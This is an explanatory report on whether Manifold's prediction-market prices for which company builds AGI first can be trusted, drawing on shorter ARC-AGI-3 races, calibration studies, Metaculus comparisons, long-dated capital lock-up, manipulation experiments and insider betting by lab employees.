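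The prices for Chinese companies are old or hard to interpret. *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* had "A Chinese company" at 3% in April 2025, but that was for having the best model within nine months. In November 2024, Manifold's *What will be true about the first AGI* had 34% for a Chinese developer, 89% for an American one and 32% for one from the EU. These add up to 155%, so the 34% can't be read as the probability that a Chinese company will be first.

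All these prices predate the strongest recent result for a Chinese laboratory. In October 2026 Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. By late November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra in the top two.

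## How far the prices can be trusted

Nobody can check a forecast of who will build AGI first until someone builds it. But Manifold's users have also bet on shorter contests between the same companies, and thousands of its markets on other subjects have resolved.

### Two shorter races between the labs

In April 2025, traders in JacobPfau's Manifold market "Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?" had OpenAI at 32%, Google at 17%, Anthropic at 14% and xAI at 10%. The copy of the page from that month predates JacobPfau's decision on the winner, so it doesn't show the result. By December there was a case for any of the top three, which had released GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. All three April prices were above the 11% that an equal split among the nine answers would give, so the traders would have beaten an equal split whichever of the three won. However, the result would partly reflect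 JacobPfau's taste in models.

Opinions about the race can quickly become outdated. In November 2023, after OpenAI fired its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft offered him a job, one trader commented that Microsoft was the obvious leader for the immediate future. Altman was back at OpenAI within days, and by April 2025 traders gave Microsoft a much lower chance than OpenAI.

Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* has a much clearer rule. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions, and ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, publishes a leaderboard of verified scores. In May 2026 the market had 22 traders, with OpenAI at 32%, Anthropic at 26%, Google at 23% and "Other" at 18%. At the start of June the best score was 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

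OpenAI passed 50% first. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's own memory features. Traders had argued over whether to count a model that needed special software from a third party, but that dispute doesn't matter here because the standard score was above 50%. The May copy doesn't show how the creator resolved the market, but OpenAI should win under the market's rules. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no published score at the time. Like ChrisProsser's market, this one is decided by which company shows a result first.

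Traders were less successful at predicting the speed of progress. In June, traders in Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* put the chance of this happening before 2027 at 52%. In May, *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, which had 75 traders, stood at 16%, and one of them put the chance below 1%. In September, ARC Prize announced that Astra, with OpenAI's memory features, had used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels it completed, which is a strong argument for resolving the second market YES.

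Prices are well calibrated if, for example, answers priced at 30% win about 30% of the time. One favourite's success is very little evidence of this. The favourite stood at 32% in both the end-of-2025 market and the ARC-AGI-3 market. If 32% was right for both, there was a 44% chance that exactly one favourite would win. If such favourites really win half the time, that chance is 50%, so one win out of two is almost as likely either way. Measuring the favourites' success rate to within five points would take about 330 independent markets. The three ARC-AGI-3 markets don't count as three separate tests, because they all depended on the same model release.

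### Accuracy across thousands of markets

Every hour, Manifold takes a 2% sample of past trades, groups them by price and compares each group's price with how often the events happened. It publishes the results on its *Calibration* page. In March 2026 the sample contained 91,000 trades and had a Brier score of 0.173. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The sample includes only yes/no questions with at least 15 traders, so it leaves out multiple-choice markets such as ChrisProsser's.

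Independent researchers have also found Manifold's prices accurate on average. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) covers 6,272 yes/no markets about events outside their creators' own lives. The final prices averaged 42.8%, and 41.9% of the markets resolved YES. But these were prices just before the close, when traders often know or almost know the answer. Only 17% of the markets still had a price between 20% and 80%. OpenAI and Google were both in that range in ChrisProsser's market in November 2025, with four years to go.

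Earlier prices contain much less information, according to *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a LessWrong post. The post compares prices at three stages of a market's life and calculates a skill score for each topic. A score of 0 means the prices predicted results no better than the topic's average rate of YES results would have, and 1 means perfect foresight.

| Topic | Markets | 3 days after opening | Halfway | 3 days before resolution |
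|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| US politics | 6,146 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

For markets that took a year to resolve, prices in the first few days had almost no predictive value. Early prices were also about eight points too high on average, though more than 6,000 markets about New Year's resolutions probably caused much of that. A commenter pointed out that the analysis wrongly excluded markets that turned out to be short or to have few traders, which nobody could have known when the early prices were set. The author agreed and decided to withdraw the post and redo the work, so these figures are only a rough guide.

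### Play money, real money and Metaculus

Play money does not seem to make forecasts much worse. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier research found that play-money markets predicted sport about as well as real-money ones, although real money helped with some other events. Hypermind's *Accuracy Report* (July 2026) found that the company's play-money markets had essentially the same Brier scores and calibration as Polymarket and Kalshi. However, Hypermind's multiple-choice markets did worse than its yes/no markets, with a skill score of 38% compared with 50%. The multiple-choice score is more relevant to ChrisProsser's market.

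Larger sums of money don't guarantee better forecasts either. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports a comparison by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets on the 2024 American elections. On PredictIt, which limited each position to $850, 93% of markets did better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, which had the most trading. But the exchanges did not all offer the same questions, so PredictIt's lead may come partly from easier ones. Within Kalshi, however, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that prices were less accurate in the low-volume markets on individual congressional districts, which ran for only six days.

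Manifold's *Is Polymarket more accurate than Manifold at p<0.05?* describes a more direct test, planned for an undergraduate thesis, using at least 150 pairs of Manifold and Polymarket markets with identical rules. In a preliminary chart of about 100 pairs, a few Manifold markets that had attracted little attention stayed mispriced for some time while Polymarket's prices moved.

Metaculus did better than Manifold on the same questions. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compared the two sites on 64 yes/no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. The average Brier score was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, and Metaculus was ahead on 48 of the 64 questions. The difference in average scores is like always giving the correct outcome a 71% chance instead of 67%. These scores can't be compared with Manifold's site-wide score of 0.173, because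 the questions were different.

The author worked for Metaculus and acknowledged that the questions were not a random sample, with many about the war in Ukraine. Metaculus also had far more forecasters on these questions than Manifold had traders, an advantage it lacked in the AGI forecasts of November 2025, when the two sites had almost equal numbers of participants. The study is therefore only a weak reason to lean slightly towards Metaculus where the two disagree about the race.

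### Why a long, vague question is harder

The markets on outside events that Chen and colleagues studied had a median of 12 traders besides the creator, compared with 60 in ChrisProsser's market. Manifold reports that calibration stops improving between 10 and 20 traders. The bigger differences are the market's vaguer question and its length; the median market in the study closed after 33 days.

Short markets give traders frequent feedback. Someone who regularly overrates OpenAI in monthly markets loses mana and either learns or has less to bet with. In a market that runs until the end of 2029, the same person can keep the price inflated for years. Traders must also predict how ChrisProsser will apply the definition of AGI, so someone who forecasts the technology well can still lose.

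Even a numerical rule can change over several years. ARC Prize changed the scoring of ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026, when the markets on it were only weeks old. It began comparing models with the median human player instead of the second-best, and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. The creator of the market on when a model would reach 50% was annoyed because people had already bet under the old scoring, but had to accept the new scoring because ARC Prize did not publish scores under the old rules. The effect was only about half a point, but a change in what people mean by AGI could matter far more.

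The evidence from resolved markets suggests that Manifold's users are good at turning available information into probabilities, especially when a market is close to resolving. That doesn't mean a 29% price for OpenAI four years before the deadline is accurate to within a point or two.

### Mana tied up until 2029

Traders have little reason to correct some of the errors they notice. In June 2022 a member of Manifold's team wrote in a comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten that long-term markets can be inaccurate because it isn't worth locking up money for ten years.

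In November 2025, the government answer in ChrisProsser's market stood at 9%, so a NO share cost about Ṁ0.91. A trader who thought the true chance was 4% could expect to get back Ṁ0.96, a profit of 5.5%, or only 1.3% a year over the four years to the deadline. The trader could make the same 5.5% on a one-month market with a similar error. Someone who thought Anthropic's 12% should be 20% could expect a better return, about 13% a year, but would still expect to lose the whole stake four times out of five.

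Overpriced outsiders are more likely to stay overpriced than underpriced favourites are to stay underpriced. Research on other betting markets, which Chen and colleagues cite, has also found that long shots tend to be overpriced and favourites underpriced, and that the error grows with the time left until a market resolves. The combined 35% for everyone outside the three leading companies is therefore probably somewhat too high. Traders can sell before the deadline, but they profit early only if other people correct the price first.

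The same comment from Manifold's team mentioned loans as a possible remedy, but Manifold had not yet decided whether to prioritise them. With a loan, Manifold returns part of a trader's stake before the market resolves, and the trader repays it afterwards. If Manifold lent half the stake without interest, the trader betting against the government answer would have half as much mana tied up, and the expected return on that mana would double to about 2.6% a year, which is still low. No loan would reduce the risk, because a trader who loses the bet must still repay it.

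### How long one person's bet can last

Moving a price in a thin market costs little, as the earlier examples showed, but the change matters only if other traders don't reverse it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested whether such changes last in 817 Manifold markets. They randomly raised each market's price by five points, lowered it by five points or left it alone, then recorded the prices every hour for 30 days.

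Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days even though the bets contained no information. A follow-up experiment on Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars had similar results. The effect faded more in markets with more traders and in those with a counterpart on another site.

In November 2025, OpenAI led Google by five points in ChrisProsser's market. A single enthusiastic trader could have created that lead weeks earlier, without any new evidence about either company. Traders can check the market's prices against the estimate on the Metaculus question, but the gap between the two sites shows that they weren't copying it.

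Manifold is more optimistic on its calibration page, where it argues that a wrong price attracts traders who can profit by correcting it. This correction works best when traders can profit soon, which they rarely can in a market that lasts until 2029.

### Bets by people inside the labs

Employees of AI companies know things that other traders don't, such as how well an unreleased model performs. If they bet on what they know, the price becomes more accurate before the news is public. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in 6,150 markets that people had created about their own plans, such as whether they would finish a thesis. The creators' bets accounted for 38% of the price movement towards the eventual outcome, compared with 9% in markets about outside events.

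An employee's knowledge is more useful for predicting the employer's next announcement than for predicting which company will reach AGI first, because that also depends on what rival companies are keeping secret.

Insiders don't always let the price reflect what they know. In May 2023, several people who knew about an unpublished statement on the risk of extinction from AI bet on Manifold that it would soon appear. Some of them agreed not to push the price above 55%, so that they could keep buying at a low price. The Center for AI Safety, which was preparing the statement, feared that a leak would weaken the launch and asked the market's creator to delete the market, but Manifold left it up.

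Bets by employees with inside information can reveal a company's plans and enrich the employees at other traders' expense, so companies have good reasons to prevent them. In late 2025 The Information reported that companies were scrambling to stop staff from betting on confidential information, at a time when bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in a week. Some real-money contracts ban both people with inside information and employees of the organisation whose ranking decides the result. Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* reproduces one such rule.

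Employees can't win cash on Manifold, so they have less reason to risk their jobs by betting. But a small bet from one employee could move ChrisProsser's market by several points, and other traders would have no reliable way to tell it from a bet on a fan's hunch. If they assumed that the buyer knew something, they wouldn't bet against the new price. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, traders learn from the price in this way, which is one reason even a random bet can have a lasting effect.
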